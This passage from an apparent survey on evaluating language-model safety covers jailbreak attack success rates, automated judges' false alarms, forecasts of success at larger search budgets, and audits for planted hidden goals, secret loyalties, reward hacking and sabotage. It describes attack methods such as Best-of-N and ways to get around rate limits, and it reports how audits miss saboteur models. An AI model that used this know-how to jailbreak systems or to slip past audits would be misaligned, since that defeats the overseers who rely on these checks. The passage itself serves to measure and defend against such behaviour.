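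In contrast, He and colleagues argue that unlimited access to a commercial model is unrealistic, because companies limit the rate of requests, watch for abuse and suspend accounts. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare robustness to the "work factor" of a lock or a cipher, and say that defenders should aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth. Menon and Cheng (2026) add in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that each extra call gives the provider another chance to detect the attacker.

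That last argument is easy to put into numbers. Let each call succeed with probability $p$, and let the service block the attacker after a failed call with probability $d$. The chance of succeeding before being blocked is

$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd}$$

With $p=0.01$ and $d=0.02$, this is 34%, however patient the attacker is. Without detection, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed in the end.

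Menon and Cheng subtract a penalty from each success, which grows with the square of the number of extra calls and reaches 20% at the attack's maximum. They did not measure any real detection rates. The penalty is relative to each attack's own maximum, so a PAIR success after 20 calls loses as much as a GCG success after 250 steps. PAIR always used its full budget, so all three of its adjusted scores are exactly 80% of the plain ASR and add no information. Menon and Cheng sensibly advise reporting the plain ASR as well.

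A test with ample compute shows whether a determined attacker can break the system at all, while a test with limited calls measures how often someone who can make that many calls will succeed. A developer who publishes a model's weights can only use the first kind of test, because nobody can limit calls to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

Even an enforced cap on calls may protect a service less than it seems to, because attackers can open several accounts, copy prompts that worked for others, or search on a different model and send the service only the result. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that prompts optimised on another open model worked for 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, with no search on Qwen3-8B itself.

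Testers can often serve both purposes with one large search. If they switch off the blocking and record the call at which each request first fails, they can also calculate the ASR at every smaller budget. With a small search, they can only extrapolate to larger budgets. The large search's figures for small budgets may still be too low, because an attack designed for 100 calls may use the early ones to explore, which an attack designed for five calls would not do.

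### When more searching makes a model look worse than it is

A long search can bias the result against a language model, because the judge assesses every reply and will sometimes flag a harmless one. If it wrongly flags each harmless reply independently with probability $f$, the probability that it flags a harmless item at least once in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-f)^N$. The table shows this probability for a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies.

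| Attempts per item | Harmless items counted as failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 392 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of replies and its errors are spread evenly across items, a perfectly safe model would have a measured ASR@100 of 39%. This is the maximum for that average error rate, and the figure is lower if the errors cluster on certain items. For example, if the judge wrongly flags 10% of replies on one item in 20 and none on the rest, the average is still 0.5%, but at most 5% of items can be wrongly counted as successful attacks.

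There is good evidence that such errors affect published results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human ratings of replies that five methods drew from four open models. One method, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR by the judge's count but the lowest after correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that people also rate as harmful).

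On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. They may be more accurate across all of a model's replies, because people rated only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, so the set contains few plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But when a single flag counts as success, the ASR depends on these doubtful replies.

The reversal between TAP and Best-of-N may partly be an effect of this kind. He and colleagues used an automated judge for that test, and Best-of-N needed far more attempts to reach its score. A few false alarms among its later successes would explain its 4.5-point lead.

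Attacks guided by the judge's score can make its verdicts less reliable, since the search may select for replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a version of GCG guided this way. On the replies this version drew from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge scored 0.48, where 0.5 means that it cannot tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The same judge scored 0.64 on replies from ordinary GCG. Human raters also did not find replies from later stages of the attacks clearly more harmful than those from early stages.

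Judges can distort comparisons even when each item gets one attempt. If the true ASR is $\alpha$ and the judge catches a share $t$ of the harmful replies, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail on half of all requests and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones, so the measured ASR is 60%. On the second, it flags 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured ASR is 46%. A tester would wrongly conclude that the second model is safer. The judge's error rates should therefore be measured on the same models and attacks as the results.

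### Confirming the hits

When each item gets many attempts, a small error in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate can greatly change an ASR corrected for the judge's mistakes. Suppose that the measured ASR is 45% after 100 attempts per item and that the judge catches every true failure. The corrected ASR is 9% if the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, 18% if it is 0.4%, and zero if it is 0.6%. To know the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to rate about 19,000 harmless replies.

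Reading the replies that the judge flags takes people much less work. On 100 harmless items with 100 attempts each, a judge with a 0.5% error rate raises about 50 false alarms. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. When a person rejects a flagged reply, the search on that item should continue until it finds a confirmed failure or uses up its budget. Otherwise the test would count the item as a survivor after a search that stopped too soon.

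If there are too many replies to read, a second judge helps, but by less than multiplying the two judges' error rates suggests. Two independent judges that each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless replies would both flag the same harmless reply once in 40,000, which over 100 attempts per item would affect 0.25% of items. If the second judge instead repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms, 14% of items would be affected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges do share mistakes, and that on several kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A second judge can also reject real failures, so people should check a sample of the disagreements.

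The same work recommends collecting several flagged replies for each item instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged replies are truly harmful, an item with one flagged reply has a 30% chance of being a real failure, and an item with five independent ones has an 83% chance. The increase is much smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake on all five.

A judge's misses usually matter less in a long search. A judge that catches 80% of harmful replies has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of three, if its errors are independent. But on an item where only one reply in 100 is harmful, the search may produce only one harmful reply, and if the judge misses it, the failure goes unrecorded. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on both its instructions and the underlying model, so a report should include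 both.

### Failures that come and go

With a random defence, the tester must also count one use of the whole system, including any vote it takes, as one attempt. The classifier in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* makes 100 random variations of its internal description of an image, classifies each one and gives the label with the most votes. If each vote has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, at least one of the 100 will almost certainly be wrong, even though the final label almost never will be.

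If users can resubmit an input and the system draws new random numbers each time, repeated submissions are a real way to attack it, and the tester should count them. Freezing the random numbers helps find faults in an attack, but the resulting ASR doesn't apply to a system that draws new ones.

When a system's outputs vary randomly, a hit may also be a fluke. If 1,000 prompts each have a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed on their first try, though they are no better than the other 990. The tester can separate lucky prompts from reliable ones by sending each successful prompt another 50 times. In those 50 tries, a prompt with a 1% chance will succeed 0.5 times on average, and one with a 60% chance will succeed about 30 times. Both prompts count as model failures found within the search budget, but the second is one an attacker can rely on.

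A model may give different replies to the same prompt even when it is set to avoid randomness. *AdversariaLLM* compares replies Llama 3.1 8B produced in batches with those it produced one at a time. The two matched across 256 tokens only 19% of the time with commonly used software and 71% of the time with corrected software. Testers should save the exact reply the judge assessed, since they may not be able to produce it again.

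### What a report should state

Readers can compare two results only if both reports give enough detail. The following list draws on the recommendations of Chouldechova, He, Zhang and their colleagues, and on the problems described above.

- What the attacker may do and know, and what counts as a failure.
- The exact version of the model, its settings, and any filters around it.
- The number and source of the items, and whether anyone checked that complying with them would be harmful.
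- The attack, how the testers adapted it, and how much effort went into tuning.
- The limit per item in target calls and at least one other unit, the number and length of runs, and the stopping rule.
- The ASR at several budgets, with the number of items and a margin of error.
- The ASR of the plain request with the same number of attempts, and of the attack on an undefended model.
- The judge, its instructions, its error rates on this model and attack, and how many hits people checked.

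A short report on an invented model could read as follows.

> The testers attacked Model A, version 3, through its public service, with default settings and all filters on. They could send any text but could not see the weights. They used 200 requests, and two people agreed in advance that answering any of them would break the developer's rules. An attacking model, tuned for three days on 40 other requests, rewrote each request using earlier replies. It had up to 100 calls to Model A per request, in four runs of 25, and stopped at the first confirmed failure. The search made about 17,000 calls to Model A and as many to the attacking model. Model A failed on 4 of the 200 requests at the first call (2%), on 18 within ten calls (9%) and on 42 within 100 (21%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 27%). Sending each request unchanged 100 times broke 5%. The same search broke 90% on a version of the model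 without safety training. The automated judge flagged 110 replies. People read them all and rejected 68, and the search continued after each rejection. By the judge's count alone, ASR@100 would have been 48%. People also read 500 randomly chosen replies that the judge had passed and found none harmful, so the judge could still be missing harm in up to 0.6% of such replies. The ASR was still rising at 100 calls. An attacker with more calls, or a better search, would probably break more than 21% of these requests.

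## Predicting what a larger search would find

In the invented report on Model A, the attack success rate (ASR) was still rising when the search ended at 100 calls per request. The testers could have continued, but making 10,000 calls on each of 200 requests would take two million calls. Several researchers have tried to predict the results of larger searches from smaller ones. Their forecasts have worked well over a tenfold increase in attempts. Forecasts over larger increases depend heavily on an assumption about the hardest items, and a small search provides almost no data on those.

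### Why the average rises slowly

By the restart formula, an item with hit probability $p$ survives $N$ independent attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. If every item had a hit probability of 1%, 37% of them would survive 100 attempts and about 0.004% would survive 1,000. In real test sets, the share of survivors falls much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined records of language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and of jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. The probability of having no success on a given item fell exponentially, consistent with the formula, but the average over items usually fell as a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of survivors by roughly the same number.

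Both can be true because the items differ. After $N$ attempts, most of the survivors are items with hit probabilities below about $1/N$, so the average depends on how many such items there are. Suppose the hit probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of items that survive is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If more of the items crowd near zero, the share falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of hit probabilities near zero is about $C\,p^{a-1}$, then for large $N$

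$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,\Gamma(a)\,N^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With $a=1$, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth of the survivors. With $a=0.3$, they leave half. The proof also works in reverse, under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the hit probabilities must have this shape near zero.

### The first fitted curve

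The jailbreak records came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, who introduced the Best-of-N attack. They made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests and noticed that the results lay close to the curve

$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}N) = k\,N^{-a}$$

When the ASR is near 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of survivors, so the equation is nearly the same power law. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. Those two points give an $a$ of about 0.28.

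Hughes and colleagues then fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the attack success rate (ASR) at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were good when the final ASR was low, but consistently underestimated it when it was high.

The search procedure also flattened some of the measured curves, because it stopped working on a request once the automated judge flagged a reply, even if a person later rejected that reply. Llama 3 8B's resistance fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the search succeeded on every request in the set within its budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average.

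### A law derived from the spread of hit probabilities

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, started from an assumed distribution instead of a fitted curve. They assume that hit probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with density

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}$$

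The constant $B(a,b)$ makes the total probability 1. A small $a$ means that many items lie close to zero. Averaging the chance of survival over this distribution gives an exact answer:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp=\frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,b)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

The approximation holds when $N$ is large. The constant in front is the same at every $N$, so it cancels when one divides the result for $N$ attempts by the result for a smaller number $n$. That leaves the anchored estimate:

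$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

Suppose a search breaks 40% of requests in 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.3. At 10,000 attempts the ratio $n/N$ is 0.01, and $0.01^{0.3}$ is about 0.25. A quarter of the 60% that survived, or 15% of all requests, should still survive, so the predicted ASR is 85%.

A smaller $a$ means slower growth. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the paper's formula gives this result.) Raising $a$ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the forecast from 76% to 90%. The value of $a$ has a much larger effect on the number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR. Under the same formula, raising the ASR from 40% to 95% requires about 50,000 attempts per request if $a$ is 0.4, about 400,000 if it is 0.3 and about 25 million if it is 0.2.

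To estimate $a$, the tester makes $n$ attempts on every request, counts the successes on each, and finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make those counts most likely. The tester therefore has to continue after the first success, since a search that stops there records much less about each item. The full counts also give the ASR at every smaller budget. If $k$ of $M$ stored replies to a request are failures of the model, the chance that a random selection of $N$ replies contains at least one is

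$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

With two failures in 100 replies, for example, ten attempts would have found one 19% of the time.

Spreading a fixed total number of attempts over many requests makes the estimate of $a$ more precise. In one of the paper's simulations, which had a total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

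Feng and colleagues tested the anchored estimate on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using 159 requests. They collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR at 1,000, then predicted it from 100. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results average 1.66.)

The baseline had an average error of 12.04 points. It uses each request's observed success rate as that request's hit probability in the restart formula, so if a request has no success in 100 attempts, its predicted chance of success stays at zero for any number of attempts. But a request with a true hit probability of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no success in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000. The Beta law does better because it gives a request with no observed successes a small hit probability instead of zero.

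The test was not very demanding, because it extended the search only tenfold and the true ASR at 1,000 was above 97% in half of the combinations, which left forecasts little room to differ. The largest error was six points, on a combination with a true ASR of 88.6%. The Beta distribution fitted the counts acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations, and the others tended to have too many requests that almost never or almost always failed. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, as the 2024 forecasts had been for the models with a high final ASR.

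### A different spread of difficulty

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law itself is wrong. In Biroli's model, hit probabilities are close to log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve:

$$\ln p \sim \mathcal{N}(-\mu,\ \sigma^2)$$

A typical request has a hit probability of $e^{-\mu}$, and $\sigma$ measures how much requests differ. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard items than a Beta distribution with a small $a$, so the exponent grows with $N$, roughly in proportion to $\ln N/\sigma^2$ when $N$ is very large. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore removes a larger share of the survivors than the one before. A forecast with a fixed exponent will be too low, which would explain the direction of the earlier errors.

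On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000 under one judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 under a stricter judge. For two models and three ways of judging replies, Biroli fitted both laws to at most 100 attempts on each of 400 requests and predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 attempts. The log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, and the Beta forecasts by 1.25 to 1.94.

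However, an "attempt" in this experiment is one altered version of the prompt, and the log-normal fit used 300 replies to each version. It therefore used 30,000 replies per request, three times as many as the 10,000 whose outcome it predicted. On the smaller of the two models, under the strictest judging, 23 requests never failed in the fitting data, compared with 39 in the test data. The fitting data therefore contained more information about the hardest requests than the test data did. A tester with 100 replies per request would have much less information for making such a prediction.

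Biroli fitted a log-normal law with $\mu=6.74$ and $\sigma=2.25$ to the 7-billion-parameter model under the strictest judging. A Beta law with $a=0.164$ and $b=18$ gives the same ASR at 10 and 100 attempts, so results at those two budgets can't distinguish between the two laws.

| Attempts per item | Log-normal law | Beta law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 30 | 14.2% | 15.1% |
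| 100 | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| 10,000 | 88.3% | 64.7% |
| 100,000 | 98.3% | 75.8% |

At the budgets shown up to 100 attempts, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point. With 159 requests, the sampling error at 26.8% is about seven points either way, which is too large to tell the laws apart from the curve. At 10,000 attempts, the curves are 24 points apart. From 100 attempts on, successive tenfold increases divide the log-normal law's survivors by 1.9, 3.4 and 7.0, but divide the Beta law's by about 1.4 or 1.5 each time.

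In the experiment, 43 of the 400 requests survived 10,000 attempts. The log-normal law gives 47 and this Beta law gives 141. This comparison makes the Beta law look worse than it should, because fitting it to the full counts would have given somewhat different parameter values, and the Beta forecasts in Biroli's test had smaller errors. But the example shows that a good fit at 100 attempts is weak evidence of a good fit at 10,000.

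Both laws describe an endless supply of requests, but a real test set is finite and so has a hardest request. Once a search has broken nearly all the other requests, the average depends on that one and falls exponentially. Biroli suspects this explains why an earlier study found that power-law growth eventually gives way to exponential growth. With 400 requests and a lenient judge, the change came at around 100 attempts on the smaller model.

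The choice of judge matters most on the hardest requests. Biroli labelled 500 replies by hand and found that only 14% of those flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter one. On the 20 hardest requests, only two of the 97 replies flagged by the lenient judge alone were harmful, so a forecast based on such data mostly predicts when the judge will next wrongly flag a reply.

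### Items that never fail

Both laws assume that every item has a hit probability above zero, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as the search grows. This limit follows from the assumption rather than from data. If a filter blocked some requests every time, for example, the forecast would still predict that the search eventually succeeds on them.

Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of items never breaks, so the ASR levels off at $1-\pi$. In the worked case above, suppose that 30% of the requests never break. The 40% that broke in 100 attempts then came from the 70% that can break, leaving another 30% that could still break. With $a$ at 0.3, the forecast for 10,000 attempts drops from 85% to 62%, and no value of $a$ can raise it above 70%.

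The extension needs a value for $\pi$, which the search can't reliably estimate because very hard items look the same as items that never fail. The 43 requests that survived in Biroli's experiment could be of either kind. A tester who reports a forecast should therefore give it for several values of $\pi$, including zero.

### The worst query among many

The forecasts so far concern more attempts on the same requests. A developer about to release a model faces a related problem, because the public will send far more queries than any test contains and a single bad one may matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test with far fewer than $n$ queries to forecast the hit probability of the worst query among $n$.

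Jones and colleagues estimate the hit probability $p$ of each test query and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a hit probability $p$ of at least one in a million, and the worst of the 1,000 has a hit probability of one in 10,000. The values of $-\ln p$ are 13.8 and 9.2, so $-\ln p$ fell by a third when the number of queries rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. If the same pattern holds for two more tenfold increases, $-\ln p$ should fall to 4.1 for the worst of 100,000 queries. That is a hit probability of 1.7%, about 170 times that of the worst query in the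 test.

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries about 19 dangerous substances. To save computation, they measured how likely the model under test was to produce one fixed harmful sentence in reply. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error here, and it happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

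A smaller experiment sampled full replies and checked them for a telltale keyword, a measure closer to what a developer wants to know. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the keyword with a probability above one half.

Many queries that are each unlikely to draw a harmful reply can together pose a large risk, so looking only at the worst query misses some of the risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Forecasts of this combined risk made from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

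The line is fitted to ten queries, so an unusual test set can change its slope considerably. The method also assumes that the public's queries resemble those in the test, and that nobody changes a query after seeing the reply. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when either assumption fails.

### Measuring rare replies directly

All these methods would improve if testers could measure very small hit probabilities instead of inferring them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They make a less safe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample replies from the copy, and correct for the difference. For $k$ replies $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the estimate is

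$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the copy gives harmful replies a tenth of the time and each is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. In 500 replies, about 50 are harmful and each counts as 0.001, so the estimate is one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, a tester would see no harmful reply 95% of the time.

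On 313 harmful requests and five open models, the estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It could also produce too low an estimate if the original model fails in a way that the copy rarely does.

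Ordinary sampling alone found many harmful answers that did not appear in single replies. When asked once, with randomness off, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Phi-4, another open model, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Some of these increases may come from the judge's false alarms, which also add up over 10,000 replies.

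Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. On one request, the estimated hit probability for Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand with the most harmful rewording. The lower figure is far too small for ordinary sampling to check, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. The hit probability therefore depends on the wording, and 10,000 attempts with one wording may produce fewer hits than a few attempts with another.

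The estimates predicted the highest hit probability among unseen queries well. However, the test split 7,725 rewordings at random, so rewordings of the same request would usually have appeared in both halves of the split. The result is therefore better evidence that the method works for new wordings than for new requests.

### Whether repeated attempts are different attempts

Every forecast here assumes that the $N$ attempts are separate draws. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 100 attempts in their own experiment were effectively one attempt repeated, because their program sent the same prompt each time with the model's randomness turned off. The fault was hard to see by reading the stored replies, which were all genuine and, because of small differences in how the computer batched its calculations, not all identical. An ASR@100 computed from such data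 is little more than ASR@1, and the flat curve would lead a forecaster to expect no gain from a larger search.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a simple test for repeated replies, which counts the distinct replies among the $N$ attempts on each item, takes the median across items, and divides it by $N$. After they turned on the model's randomness and reran everything, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments.

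A low value is a warning that needs checking, because the cause may be harmless. A filter that blocks a request usually returns the same prepared refusal each time, so a hundred identical replies may only mean that the filter worked. A high value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counts two replies that differ by one word as distinct and so misses attempts that are very similar but not identical.

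### When the forecast fails

The laws assume that an item's hit probability stays the same across attempts. An attacker who learns from earlier replies can raise it, which is why Biroli does not apply the log-normal law to attacks that revise their prompts. In an experiment by Jain, Hartmann and Li, the only attackers who succeeded were those who could see their earlier attempts, so a forecast based on the other attackers would have missed nearly all the successes. Learning which attacks to use has a similar effect. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), attackers left with only weak methods reached an average ASR of about 50% if they learned between attempts and about 20% if they chose methods at random.

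A forecast also applies only to the kind of requests it was fitted to. Biroli fitted the log-normal law to half of the 400 requests, and it predicted the other half well under the stricter judging, but both halves came from the same collection. On a second collection, with the lenient judge, typical hit probabilities differed by a factor of about three between categories of request, so a test set with a different mix would have given a different curve. Feng and colleagues also describe their fitted values as properties of the chosen requests, not constants of the model.

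When few attempts succeed, there is little data to base a forecast on. On that second collection, under the strictest judging, 135 of 200 requests survived 1,950 attempts, and every law that Biroli tried predicted the survivors almost equally well, so the result can't show which law to trust at a larger budget. With no successes at all, the range of plausible forecasts is wider still. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 159 requests and none succeeds. The 95% upper limit on the average hit probability is 3 in 15,900, or about 0.019%. If every request had that hit probability, 10,000 attempts on each would break about 85% of them.

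## Searching for hidden behaviours and internal features

In the searches described so far, the tester knew what would count as a failure, but an auditor looking for hidden behaviours does not. A model might favour one company's products, or damage code written for one employer, and behave normally in every test that doesn't involve that company or employer. If the audit finds nothing, nobody can say how much it missed. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour through training and count how often an auditor who doesn't know what it is finds it, much as Zimmermann and colleagues planted failures to check image attacks.

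### Automated auditors

In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported tests of three automated auditors, each a language model with tools. The first had to name a goal that researchers had trained a model to hide. It could chat with the model, search the model's training data and inspect its internal activity. Single investigations succeeded 13% of the time, partly because the auditor tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

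Four independent investigations with a 13% chance each would produce at least one right answer 43% of the time, and ten would do so 75% of the time. But someone would still have to identify the right answer among the wrong ones, and a guess about a hidden goal takes more testing to confirm than a misclassified image. Anthropic developed the auditor on the same model it used for the test, so both success rates may be too high.

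The second auditor held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A person still had to read the many suspicious conversations the auditor produced. The third auditor built tests for a behaviour a researcher had named. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

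### Better tools against more runs

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it stopped after writing 25,000 tokens and submitted ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

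| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text completion | about 35% |
| Chat, plus text completion with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of earlier automated audits | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a method that pushes the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the tested model continue a passage outside the chat format, where it may reveal what it has learned to hide. Agents with the plain version of this tool did not use it in two-thirds of their runs. A version with a helper model, which wrote up to 100 varied openings at once, removed that problem. Some other tools lowered the success rate because the agents followed false leads.

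The success rates behind these averages differ widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With the audit summaries, the counts were 37 and 41, respectively. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 15 of 16 with the helper's text-completion prompts. At the chat-only rate, an auditor would need 47 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

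The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. On the harder models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

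A tester can use these rates to estimate roughly how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose the tester initially puts that chance at 10%, and the audit never reports a hidden behaviour that isn't there. If the audit finds existing hidden behaviours 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. If it finds them 22% of the time, the chance falls only to 8%.

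### What the auditor knows at the start

A hint can raise the hit probability from almost nothing to a useful level. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models of three sizes to encourage extreme, harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician. The models did this only when the user already held certain extreme views, and then in about 70% of conversations.

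Lamerton and Roger then tried five simple auditing techniques, with 30 replies per technique. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing on any model, even when they knew what kind of conversation would activate the loyalty. Once they knew the name, each technique succeeded 0% to 17% of the time on the three main models. If all 150 replies from one model at one level of knowledge were misses, the 95% upper limit on the hit probability would be 2%. That limit applies to prompts like the auditors' own, not to the conversations in which the model misbehaved 70% of the time.

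Petri is a program in which one language model, the auditor, invents scenarios to test another. When the auditor was given the full answer, it brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of audits of the three trained models, but it also drew loyal-looking replies from the smallest untrained model in 70% of audits. Without the untrained model for comparison, a tester might have mistaken replies prompted by the auditor's suggestions for signs of a hidden loyalty.

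The form of the questions also affects what a search finds. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted a preference for owls in one small model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. Petri normally looks for harmful conduct, so they rewrote its instructions to look for unusual preferences. They also told it to ask very short questions, each in a fresh conversation, because a long conversation tends to hide a weak preference. In 30 sessions per model, with up to 30 turns each, the new version named the right preference 37% and 33% of the time. The AuditBench agent did so 13% and 17% of the time.

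Even at the lowest of these rates, 30 sessions would almost certainly include a right answer. Talaei and colleagues nevertheless report the share of successful sessions, because counting any success in 30 is unreliable when the auditor doesn't know the subject. Such an auditor can't tell whether "owls" or some other report is right. Running the same number of sessions on the original model would help, since a planted preference should recur more often in reports on the altered model.

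Talaei and colleagues made each session more likely to find the hidden preference instead of running more sessions. They attached a small trainable component to the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect model. The component was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it copied mainly the strongest and most consistent one, which made the preference more obvious. Petri's success rate rose from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta. The method needs the original model's weights and the suspect model's output probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have.

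Hints also change the results for behaviours that nobody planted. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Each pairing of auditor and tested model had about 20 audits of up to 60 turns. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average score, on a scale from 1 to 10, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Giving the auditor records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

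The auditor received the benchmark's one-paragraph summary along with the records, but the summary alone produced nearly all of that rise. A tester who supplied only the codebase would have reported that these models rarely cheat. Nobody knows the models' true rate of cheating, so the experiment can't show which setting gave the most accurate score.

None of these experiments shows what longer investigations would achieve. The limits of 25,000 tokens, 30 turns and 60 turns applied to different auditors with different tasks, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of length.

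### Hits that disappear in a summary

An automated audit can turn up evidence of a hidden behaviour that its summary results don't reveal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Its overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A person who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours.

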